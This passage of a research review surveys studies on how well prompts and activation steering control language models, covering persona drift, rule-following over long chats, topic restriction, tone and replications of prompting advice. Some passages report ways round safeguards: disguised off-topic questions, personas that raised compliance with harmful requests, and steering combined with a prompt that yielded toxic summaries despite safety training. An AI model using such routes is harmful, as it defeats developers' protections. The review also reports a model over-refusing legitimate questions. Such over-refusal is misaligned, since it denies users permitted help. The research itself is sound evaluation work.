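to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the context and s sets the strength. Because softmax takes exponentials, this multiplies each prompt token's weight by (n/P)^s before rescaling. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 5,000 tokens, s = 0.5 gives a factor of 10. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share would rise from 1% to 9%.

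In Pythia-160m, boosting attention to the prompt at full strength (s = 1) lowered α in the last layer measured from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to the opening of the text after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. The much larger drop from extra attention to the prompt supports dilution as a cause of its fading influence.

Xiang then gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% without a boost to 94% at s = 0.5. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

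In Pythia-160m, the boost raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.6% at s = 0.5 and by 16.1% at s = 1. In the larger Qwen model, it raised the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. A constant boost of the same average strength worked equally well and led to less discussion of the instruction, so the boost didn't need to grow with the context.

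The benefit was less clear in conversation. In each of eight turns, a user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. The larger Qwen model kept to French throughout in 78% of conversations without a boost and 91% with a mild one. With 32 conversations per condition, this difference could be due to chance.

### Personas over 100 rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas in much longer conversations, using scripted questions instead of a second model. The seven instruction-tuned models included Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system prompts described eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the conceited hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. The prompts told the models to stay in character even if someone asked whether they were an AI.

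Each conversation had 102 rounds. In one kind, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The team cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the preceding conversation differed. The longest conversation had about 110,000 tokens, which fit within the models' context windows.

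A judge model rated how well the replies fit the character's knowledge, style and role. All three ratings fell over the conversation, and more so with ordinary requests than with interviews. On a personality questionnaire, the answers became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave without a persona. The team also used software to find groups of tokens that distinguish in-character replies from ordinary ones, such as the word "Magnificent" for Gaston. The software found 41% fewer of these groups after the last round than at the start.

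Personas therefore drifted toward the model's default behavior. In Bayesian terms, the persona description is early evidence for an unusual kind of writer, and each routine exchange about recipes or travel is evidence for an ordinary assistant. An interview keeps supplying evidence for the character, but the persona faded even in interviews.

This drift can defeat the purpose of a persona even when no single answer is wrong. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to guide students with questions but gradually starts giving them the answers. Drift can also undo a persona's harmful effects. At first the personas made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but refusals rose toward the usual level as the conversations went on.

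Larger models drifted less, but the effect remained statistically significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's ratings of the dialogue were within one point of a human rater's on a five-point scale in 94% of cases but matched exactly in only 64%. The questions also came from a fixed list, so no user objected when the model fell out of character.

### Rules over 50 turns

Rules about form and style are easier to check than a persona. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected rules that users had set in real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns." They kept 1,446 that apply to most tasks, that models seldom satisfy by default, and that judge models can assess consistently. Choosing rules that models seldom satisfy by default makes the test harder than many real uses, since a model will mostly follow a rule that matches its habits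 even without the prompt.

The team built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested 11 models. A turn counted as correct only if the reply satisfied every rule in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

| How the user set the rules | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
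| One rule at the start, then two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The largest drop is partly due to the task getting harder, from one rule in the first turn to three in the last. Even without drift, a model that obeyed each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all three only 73% of the time. The first two rows are better evidence of drift because their rules stay the same throughout.

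Some early instructions may also have been missing, because the software dropped the oldest part of a conversation when it outgrew the model's context window. This can't explain the last row, because the user had stated every rule in force within the previous 15 turns.

In another version, the user replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, then usually fell faster than it had after the first rule. Uniform attention can't explain this recovery, because it would give a new rule in a long context the same small share of attention as an old rule of equal length. The models evidently gave a new rule more weight, or followed it more easily because they hadn't yet written any replies that broke it.

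The model GPT-oss-120B judged the replies. On test answers written to obey or break a rule, it recognized 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers. The reported accuracy is therefore probably too low, but this error affects the measured decline only if it grows over the conversation.

### Recalling a rule and obeying it

Newer and larger models can do much better. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user stated one lasting rule, such as using exactly three bullet points in every response. Later questions stayed on the same subject and, without mentioning the rule, created pressure to break it, for instance by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. A reply passed only if it obeyed the rule and answered the question.

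| Turn | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that passed | 90.9% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 90.0% |

The average hardly changed. Individual models ranged from 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash to 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini passed only 64% of its tests at turn 3, so most of its failures weren't due to the length of the conversation. Each model had only 25 tests at each turn, so one reply changes a model's score at a given turn by four points.

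Whenever a reply failed, the team copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%), or 27 of 32 excluding Gemini. The models could usually still access the rule when asked about it, even though it had not controlled their replies, so loss of access to the prompt is a poor explanation for most of these failures.

A further test ran six of the models for 50 turns, with rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could always restate the numerical rules but obeyed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures on these rules involved counting something in the reply. Models also miscount in short conversations, so the failures may have more to do with counting than with how far back the rule was given.

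Ma and Liu (2025) reported even greater stability in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts or rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Up to 200 turns followed, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. The models kept the key facts and instructions far better than Ma and Liu had expected.

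The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the 200-turn test, every turn required a summary or an answer that depended on the 12 items. The request referred back to the original information, and a correct answer repeated it in the recent context. In the persona study, a request for a shortbread recipe did neither. The 200-turn test therefore mainly shows that models can retrieve information from a long conversation when they need it. It is weaker evidence about whether a rule on tone will affect a reply to an unrelated question.

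A model may not follow even a fresh instruction. In another of Ma and Liu's tests, GPT-4o wrote only 326 words when a prompt asked for 1,000. A failure late in a conversation counts as drift only if the model would have followed the same instruction at the start.

### Remedies

Repeating the instruction is the simplest remedy. Zhu and Yuan found that restating a rule after a model had broken it led to full recovery in 49 of the 79 cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 53%. They also tried a preventive method, in which software records the current rule, adds it to the prompt again, and checks the reply against it. Adding the rule without checking the reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens.

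Repetition can also enforce a rule that no longer applies. When the user changed a rule but the software's record still contained the old one, the model followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the record reduced this to zero. Developers who repeat instructions automatically therefore have to track the user's changes.

None of these studies tested whether moving an instruction later, without repeating it, would help. The recovery after a new rule in Canaverde and colleagues' test suggests that a late position may help, but the rule's content changed along with its position, so the test can't separate their effects.

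A third approach is to shorten the rest of the context. Under uniform attention, cutting the text after a 50-token instruction from 4,950 tokens to 450 raises the instruction's share of attention from 1% to 10%. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shortens the context selectively. A small classifier identifies lasting instructions, which the system places at the start of the context at every turn. The system includes earlier exchanges in full if they are closely related to the new question, compresses the model's replies in less closely related ones, and leaves out the rest.

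With Mistral-7B, this raised the average quality score in conversations of more than 60 turns from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10, and cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds. It made almost no difference to quality in two-turn conversations. Keeping only the five most recent exchanges lowered the long-conversation score to 5.03, because later questions sometimes depended on earlier material.

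Removing the separate store of instructions reduced the system's score for following them from 8.18 to 1.95. But without it, the system selected earlier exchanges only by their similarity to the current question, and a rule such as "start every answer with O" resembles few questions. The instruction may have been missing from the context, so the drop doesn't show how much putting the instruction at the start helped.

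## 2024–2026: how well prompts steer topic and tone

"Plug and Play Language Models" (2019), which introduced the PPLM method for steering a model while it writes, never tested a prompt that simply asked for a topic. Instruction tuning made such a prompt the obvious baseline, and from 2024 several teams measured how well it works within a single text.

### Plain requests against dedicated control methods

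Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared plain requests with four methods that researchers had developed mainly for base models. All four raise or lower the probability of each candidate token according to how well it serves the target attribute. In the method called FUDGE, the new probability of token xᵢ is proportional to

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × s^α

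where s is a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute, and α sets the strength. NeuroLogic has the model complete the text after each candidate token and scores the result. DExperts takes s from two small models, one trained on text with the attribute and one on text that violates it. AIR is a variant of DExperts designed to cope better with a badly chosen α.

The requests were minimal. For sentiment, for example, the model received the start of a text and the sentence "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment". A second version added two worked examples. Three crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 10, with 20 texts per method for the topic task and 50 for the other tasks. The table gives the average ratings for texts by Mistral-7B-Instruct and texts that Ashok wrote as a human comparison.

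| Method | World news topic | Exciting story | Sensationalist news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.79 | 6.76 | 7.08 |
| Plain request | 7.89 | 7.53 | 7.20 |
| Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.55 | 7.04 |
| FUDGE | 7.14 | 6.97 | 7.18 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.21 | 7.03 | 6.93 |
| DExperts | 7.20 | 6.84 | 6.91 |
| AIR | 6.97 | 6.72 | 6.49 |
| Human writer | 7.84 | 7.44 | 7.24 |

The plain request did about as well as the human writer and at least as well as every dedicated method. The same was true for positive sentiment, where it scored 8.11 and the best dedicated method scored 7.63. But the raters also gave fairly high scores to uncontrolled text. The plain request added only 0.12 points over that text on sensationalism, which is hardly evidence of control. The gain of 1.1 points on topic is more convincing. The human scores came from a single writer, so they are a weak measure of human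 ability, and that writer beat the plain request on ironic stories, 7.91 to 7.65.

Some openings were hard to continue in the requested tone. When asked to continue "And ignorance of them contributes" positively, the model added "to the overall quality of life", which is positive but makes no sense.

Requests about form worked much less often. When the researchers asked for exactly five words, only 12% of the outputs had five, and when they asked for exactly ten, 14% had ten. The model wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time, but neither prompting nor NeuroLogic ever produced a text with exactly two verbs. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023. Larger models count better, although Zhu and Yuan still found counting errors in 2026.

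### Keeping a conversation on its topic

A bank's chatbot has to stay on its assigned topic even when the user changes the subject. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA created data to train and test models for this. They had a model generate 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, taxes and banking. For each scenario, the model wrote a detailed system prompt and two conversations that followed it, for a total of 1,080 conversations. It then wrote five off-topic user messages, called distractors, for each conversation.

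Some distractors are harder to recognize as off-topic than others. After a chatbot has confirmed a flight to Miami, "Can you recommend a good book to read?" is an abrupt change of subject, but a question about the best beaches near Miami is harder to catch because it follows naturally from the booking.

GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models, turned away 74% of the distractors that GPT-4 had written, but only 52.5% of the 100 that two experts wrote for banking conversations. The open model Mixtral turned away 47% of GPT-4's distractors and 5% of the experts'. The experts' messages were closer in meaning to the preceding turn, and more of them broke a rule about tone or the order of the conversation instead of simply leaving the permitted subject. Nearly all models also became more susceptible to distractors as conversations grew longer.

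These rates may be too low. The software detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", which the system prompt had told the model to use. A reply that used other words to guide the user back to banking could count as a failure.

Fine-tuning worked far better than the system prompt alone. NVIDIA's own 43-billion-parameter model turned away 10% of the experts' distractors before training on the dataset and 95% afterward, although the training data contained no banking conversations. The share of legitimate messages it answered fell only slightly, from 99% to 97%.

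In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on newer open models. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialized assistants. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behavior and gave a fixed reply for anything out of scope. The off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The team also had a Llama model disguise each question as a request in the assistant's field without changing its content.

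| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

The best models refused almost every plain off-topic question, but an exam question in the middle of a scheduling chat is an obvious change of subject. The disguised questions are a deliberate attack, so ordinary users would see this failure less often than the last column suggests. Mistral handled the disguised questions best, partly because it refused so many questions overall, including more than a quarter of those it should have answered.

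Lei and colleagues then added reminders to the prompt. Reminders of the rules in the system prompt improved off-topic refusals by 41% for Llama 3.3 and 27% for a smaller Qwen3 model. Reminders of the content of the user's question gave gains of up to 23%. Activation steering helped little. Chat models are trained to answer whatever the user asks, which works against a rule about topic, and the reminders strengthen the rule's influence.

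### Topic and sentiment in summaries

Summaries are a useful test of control because invented facts are easy to notice when the source text is available. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity with prompting, activation steering, and both together.

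The news articles came from a collection in which each article has two main topics from a list of 50. The neutral prompt was "Write a three sentence summary of the article." To encourage a topic, the researchers added an instruction to focus on it, with a description or keywords. To discourage it, they asked the model to focus on the article's other topic. For sentiment, they asked the model to emphasize either positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints, or negative consequences and criticism.

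For steering, they collected about 50 to 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the target attribute. They recorded the model's activations a at the last token of each text and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

Here x⁺ is the text with the attribute and x⁻ its opposite. As the model writes, the software adds λv to the activations, where λ is the steering strength. As an invented example, suppose the activations have only two entries and the average difference v is (0.6, −0.2). At λ = 2, an activation of (1.0, 0.5) becomes (2.2, 0.1). A negative λ pushes the text away from the attribute.

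The topic score averages four measures, all based on which words a summary contains. They rely on a topic model, a statistical model that represents each topic as a list of weighted words. One measure adds up the weights of the topic's words that occur in the summary and divides by the total weight of the list. For sentiment, Braun and colleagues averaged a word-based score and a neural classifier's score, both from −1 to 1. For readability, they averaged two scores, but one rises as text gets harder and the other falls, so the table gives only the one that estimates the US school grade a reader would need. All figures are for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters.

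| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Reading level (grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 14.3 |
| Steering, λ = −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 13.7 |
| Discouraging prompt | 0.13 | −0.30 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

For readability, the discouraging prompt asked for complex language and the encouraging one for simple language.

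Prompts barely changed the topic in this model, moving the score only from 0.13 to 0.16. They changed sentiment and reading level much more, about as much as moderate steering did. Strong steering had the largest effect on topic and sentiment. Part of its advantage on topic may come from the scoring, because a steered model tends to repeat words associated with the target. The measures give higher scores for those words and low scores to summaries that cover the topic in different vocabulary.

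Strong steering also damaged the text, while prompting had almost no effect on quality. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini rated the fluency of unsteered summaries at 0.98 out of 1. Steering for readability lowered the rating to 0.93 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = 2. As steering grew stronger, the first problem was usually invented detail that suited the requested attribute. One article reported that, after a passenger jet crashed in Ukraine, the airline Finnair had to retract a claim that it didn't fly over the country. Steered toward positive sentiment at λ = 1.5, the small Llama model wrote that people had praised Finnair for its efforts to reassure passengers. At higher strengths, summaries collapsed into repeated words.

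Prompts worked better in larger models. Asking for a topic had no meaningful effect in the 1-billion-weight Llama but did work in the versions with 3 and 8 billion weights. Even in these larger versions, asking for an article's second topic did not reduce the share of the first topic. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting in small models and that the two are about equal in larger ones.

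Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, a prompt plus steering at λ = 0.5 or −0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone needed roughly three times that strength to do the same. The weaker steering damaged the text less, but the combination also degraded it once λ passed about 1. Switching steering off at tokens where the activations already matched the target protected quality but weakened control.

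### From general intent to exact wording

Prompting clearly did best in two larger comparisons. The first, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested prompting, fine-tuning and a range of activation methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. It used 500 concepts for each of the four network layers it examined. One concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, which a steered model should mention in its answers to unrelated instructions.

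A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score was their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low score on any one of the three lowers H sharply, and a zero makes H zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting had the highest overall scores, followed by fine-tuning.

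Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. They did poorly on AxBench, but a reply to it, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that they can outperform simple baselines, so their ranking is in dispute.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the ranking depends on how specific the target is. Their test, SteerEval, covers language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels. Level 1 sets a general intent, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 sets a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis. Level 3 sets exact wording, such as including the word "hooray". Each domain has eight concepts per level, making 72 in all, and each concept has 30 test questions. The researchers had a model rewrite the questions so they wouldn't hint at the concept.

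They compared two kinds of prompt, an instruction alone and an instruction with three examples, against three activation methods. DiffMean uses the average difference in activations between matching and nonmatching texts, as Braun and colleagues did. PCA also derives its vector from activation statistics, while RePS trains the vector on preferred and rejected answers. The scoring follows AxBench but uses a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic means for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, averaged over the three domains.

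| Method | Level 1, intent | Level 2, manner | Level 3, wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

Prompting clearly led overall, but most of its lead came from level 3, which tests exact wording. At level 1, DiffMean and RePS did as well as prompting. At level 3, DiffMean scored about the same as no steering. An instruction can name the word "hooray", while a vector that makes text more enthusiastic raises the probability of many enthusiastic words at once. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

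Adding examples helped with general targets, but the gains mostly leveled off after the first few. When the target was exact wording, more examples sometimes lowered the score, possibly because the model picked up incidental features of the examples.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues found the same difference between general and specific targets when they tested activation steering alone in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). They generated 1.42 million steered texts with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They counted a text as a success if it showed the target concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Depending on the model and method, steering succeeded 7% to 15% of the time for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, and 13% to 30% of the time for discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question.

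These rates look very low because they include every strength the team tried. Weak steering left the concept out, strong steering made the text incoherent, and the range that worked in between varied by concept. One method needed about 20 times as much strength in two of the models as in the third. Fan and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from the model's activations over the first few tokens, which would save developers from generating full texts at every strength.

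### Why the comparisons seem to disagree

Braun and colleagues report that steering gives stronger control than prompting, while AxBench and SteerEval rank prompting first. Four differences between the studies explain most of this disagreement.

Model size is the simplest explanation for the differing results. Braun and colleagues' table showing that steering beats prompting covers a model with 1 billion weights, which follows instructions poorly. AxBench and SteerEval used models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and Braun and colleagues found that neither method was clearly better for larger models.

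The studies also differ in the steering strength they use. Braun and colleagues report the effect at λ = 2, regardless of the quality of the text. The other two studies use the strength with the best overall score, which excludes settings that make the text repetitive or irrelevant.

The scoring rule has a similar effect. Suppose a prompted text scores 3 for the concept and 4 for both relevance and fluency, while a steered text scores 4 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency. If only the concept counts, as in the table from Braun and colleagues, the steered text wins by 4 to 3. Under the SteerEval rule, which takes the harmonic mean of all three scores, the prompted text wins by 3.6 to 2.4.

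Xu and colleagues' data also show this reversal. At level 1 in Gemma 2, the average concept score was 2.66 for the instruction, 3.02 for DiffMean and 3.10 for RePS. Steering therefore expressed the general intent more strongly, but lost that advantage because its output was less relevant and fluent. The personality tests in *What Can We Actually Steer?* showed the same trade-off.

The last difference is in the targets. Braun and colleagues tested broad properties of a whole text, which resemble level 1. AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, many of them narrow, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why prompting did so well on AxBench.

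These results favor prompting whenever the model follows instructions well or the target can be named precisely. Steering is more useful for setting a broad tone in a small model, at a strength the developer has tested. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering directly, while in a prompt they can only use words to request a slightly or much stronger tone. The formality tests by Cheng and colleagues showed that models respond to such requests imprecisely.

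### Asking for an emotion

In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) tested which kinds of prompt best control emotional tone. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 40 factual questions and 40 that invited an opinion, and asked it to answer each one in six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A typical prompt was "Answer the following question expressing disgust. What is the capital of France?"

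A classifier labeled the emotion in each of the 480 answers. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well these labels matched the requested emotions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and mistaken emotions. The table gives the best prompt of each type and the share of factual questions the model answered correctly.

| Method | Emotion score | Correct factual answers |
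|---|---|---|
| No emotion requested | not applicable | 100% |
| Request with a persona | 0.739 | 97.5% |
| Request to explain how the answer expresses the emotion | 0.533 | 97.5% |
| Request with six human-written examples | 0.785 | 97.5% |
| Examples with explanations | 0.697 | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 96 examples | 0.743 | 90.4% |

The simplest request, without a persona, scored 0.738. Telling the model to be a man named Paul added almost nothing, and most other personas lowered the score. Enclosing the question in symbols such as triple quotation marks, as prompting guides often recommend, lowered it to between 0.527 and 0.700. Asking for an explanation lowered it most, partly because the model often gave one-word answers to factual questions, followed by a claim that the word was emotional.

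Scores for prompts with examples depended heavily on which examples the researchers used. One set of six human-written examples scored 0.785. Another set of six, written by a different person for a different question, scored 0.645, which was worse than using no examples. Examples from a language model scored 0.605, and lines from a dataset of labeled dialogue scored 0.533. The researchers also picked the best of many prompts on the same questions they used to report its score, which favors prompts that did well by chance. The evidence that examples beat a plain request is therefore weak, but the evidence that badly matched examples lower scores is good.

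The model copied the examples' emotion, along with any emojis and hashtags they contained. An example shows every feature of its style, including those the user didn't mean to request.

Expressing an emotion made a few answers less useful. In the errors under prompting, the model usually expressed the emotion by not answering, rather than by stating a falsehood. For instance, it wrote that it was sad that it didn't know the chemical formula for table salt. The answers were also easier to read than the neutral ones. Fine-tuning made the answers worse than prompting did, with repeated phrases and a wrong answer about the world's longest river, but it used only 96 training examples.

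Some emotions are probably easier to set than others. The scores above combine all six, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) measured each emotion separately for activation steering in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who judged how intense the target emotion was in texts that a version of Llama 3 generated at eight steering strengths.

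Steering strength had the largest effect on disgust and fear. It accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings of disgust, 54% for fear and only 4% for surprise, after the analysis set aside variation from other sources. The order may differ for prompts, because a prompt relies on what the model associates with the word "surprise", while the vector came from Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions.

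### Changes the user did not request

A prompt that sets the tone can also change other properties of the text. Using their geometric measure, Chang and colleagues found severe side effects in every model they tested. Often, nearly all of the change was in properties the prompt hadn't asked to change.

Within each family of models, better models had somewhat lower overall error and came somewhat closer to making the full requested change, but the side effects remained. More detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, a numerical scale from 1 to 10, and telling the model what not to change all brought minor improvements over a direct request.

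Braun and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. In their summaries, prompting for one property left the others almost unchanged, except that requests for toxic text also made the sentiment more negative. The two findings are compatible because Braun and colleagues compared averages over many summaries. If a prompt made some texts harder to read and others easier, the changes would cancel out. Chang and colleagues measured each rewrite separately and reported unintended change as a share of the total change, which can be large even when the total is small.

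The studies also covered different properties. Chang and colleagues included reading difficulty and formality, which tend to change together in ordinary writing. This makes it hard for a model trained on such writing to make a text both more formal and easier to read. Braun and colleagues measured sentiment and readability, which are less closely connected.

### The model's default style

A model writes in a default style when the prompt doesn't request one. Without a requested emotion, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave neutral answers to 38 of Sahler and Jentzsch's 40 factual questions. Of its 40 answers to the more open questions, 21 were joyful, 17 neutral, one angry and one fearful. When a prompt requests joy, the model would therefore often have written joyfully anyway, and a test that includes many such prompts overstates control. The same problem affected the sensationalist news stories in Ashok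 and Póczos's study, where uncontrolled text already scored almost as high as the human writer's.

A model can readily produce a feature it rarely shows by default if the prompt names that feature. Without steering, Gemma 2 scored 0.58 out of 4 on general personality targets in SteerEval and 1.61 on sentiment. An instruction raised these scores to 2.99 and 3.18, leaving personality nearly as high as sentiment. Scores for exact wording started even lower, at 0.07, and rose to 3.12.

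Defaults that developers have deliberately trained, such as avoiding toxic language through safety training, are harder to change. When Braun and colleagues asked for summaries in "toxic and harmful language", the toxicity score of the smallest Llama model rose only from 0.00 to 0.01, and larger Llama models complied in a minority of cases. Steering alone produced toxic text only at strengths that ruined the summary, but moderate steering combined with a prompt asking for toxic language produced toxic summaries that were still readable.

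Other habits persist because the user never names them. A user who asks for enthusiasm doesn't specify sentence length, paragraph structure or favorite phrases, so the model can comply and keep its usual patterns in all three. The tests in AxBench and SteerEval would not detect this, because they score the requested concept, relevance and fluency, not how much a model's enthusiastic and solemn texts still resemble each other. Adding examples did not reliably help in these studies. On Ashok and Póczos's ironic stories, adding two examples to the request lowered the irony rating from 7.65 to 7.18.

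## 2025–2026: common prompting advice is retested

By 2024 there were so many papers on prompting that *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to help sort them. It kept 1,565 of 4,247 papers and identified 58 techniques for text prompts. Many are variations on a few simple suggestions: ask the model to reason step by step, show it examples, give it a role such as "travel writer", or add a phrase with emotional weight, such as "This is important to my career". Users and researchers also debated whether politeness helps.

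Schulhoff and colleagues wrote that giving a model a role may improve accuracy in some cases, and warned that each of their recommendations about examples could hurt performance on some tasks.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes tuning a prompt for one model, task and dataset from making a claim about prompts that further experiments could refute. One such claim is that asking for step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy on math problems. Since 2024, several teams have tested claims like this on newer models, mostly measuring accuracy rather than tone or topic.

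### The original claims

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that models solved more problems when the examples in the prompt included the reasoning as well as the answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. An example that asks how many balls Jack has in two baskets of three would include the sentence "One basket contains 3 balls, so two baskets contain 3 * 2 = 6 balls." Everything a model writes becomes part of its context, so a model that writes out the steps first draws its answer from p(answer | question, steps) instead of p(answer | question), and the right number is much more probable after "3 * 2 =".

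Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough without the examples. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) gives the average improvement as 39.91% in Wei's study of five models and 35.93% in Kojima's study of 17.

The claim for emotional phrases was weaker from the start. In 2023 Li and colleagues tested 11 of them, including "You'd better be sure", and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the study had emphasized whichever phrase worked best. When they averaged the published scores over all the phrases, the improvement was 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% across all the tests.

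### Step-by-step reasoning

For their own tests, Vaugrante and colleagues hand-picked 150 questions from each of five sets of reasoning problems, because the full sets contained many faulty questions. In June 2024 they gave these to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with and without each technique. Averaged over all models and questions, "Let's think step by step" did not change accuracy. Emotional phrases and expert roles each added about 1 percentage point, but neither gain was statistically significant. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models but none of the others.

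The test could have missed moderate effects in individual models. With 150 questions, a gain of 8.7 points for Llama 3 70B on one set was not significant, while a loss of 11.3 points on another set was. There were 30 such comparisons for step-by-step reasoning, so chance alone would make one or two look significant. The pooled result is more reliable, and it is far below the gains from 2022. The published version of the study, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), covered seven models and six techniques and again found almost no significant differences.

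In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs did find a benefit from telling models to "think step by step". They ran each prompt 25 times on every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The instruction raised the average score by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant.

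The Wharton figures compare the phrase with an order to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", while Vaugrante and colleagues compared it with a prompt that left the model free to reason. When the Wharton team removed all instructions about how to answer, most models wrote out some reasoning anyway. Written reasoning therefore still helps these models, but users rarely need to ask for it. The different comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't reason unprompted in the tests by Vaugrante and colleagues, and the phrase still made no significant difference there.

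Reasoning generally raised average scores, but it also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points. A small chance of error on each attempt is enough to cause this. If the probability of a correct answer to an easy question falls from 100% to 96%, the probability of 25 correct answers in a row falls to 36%.

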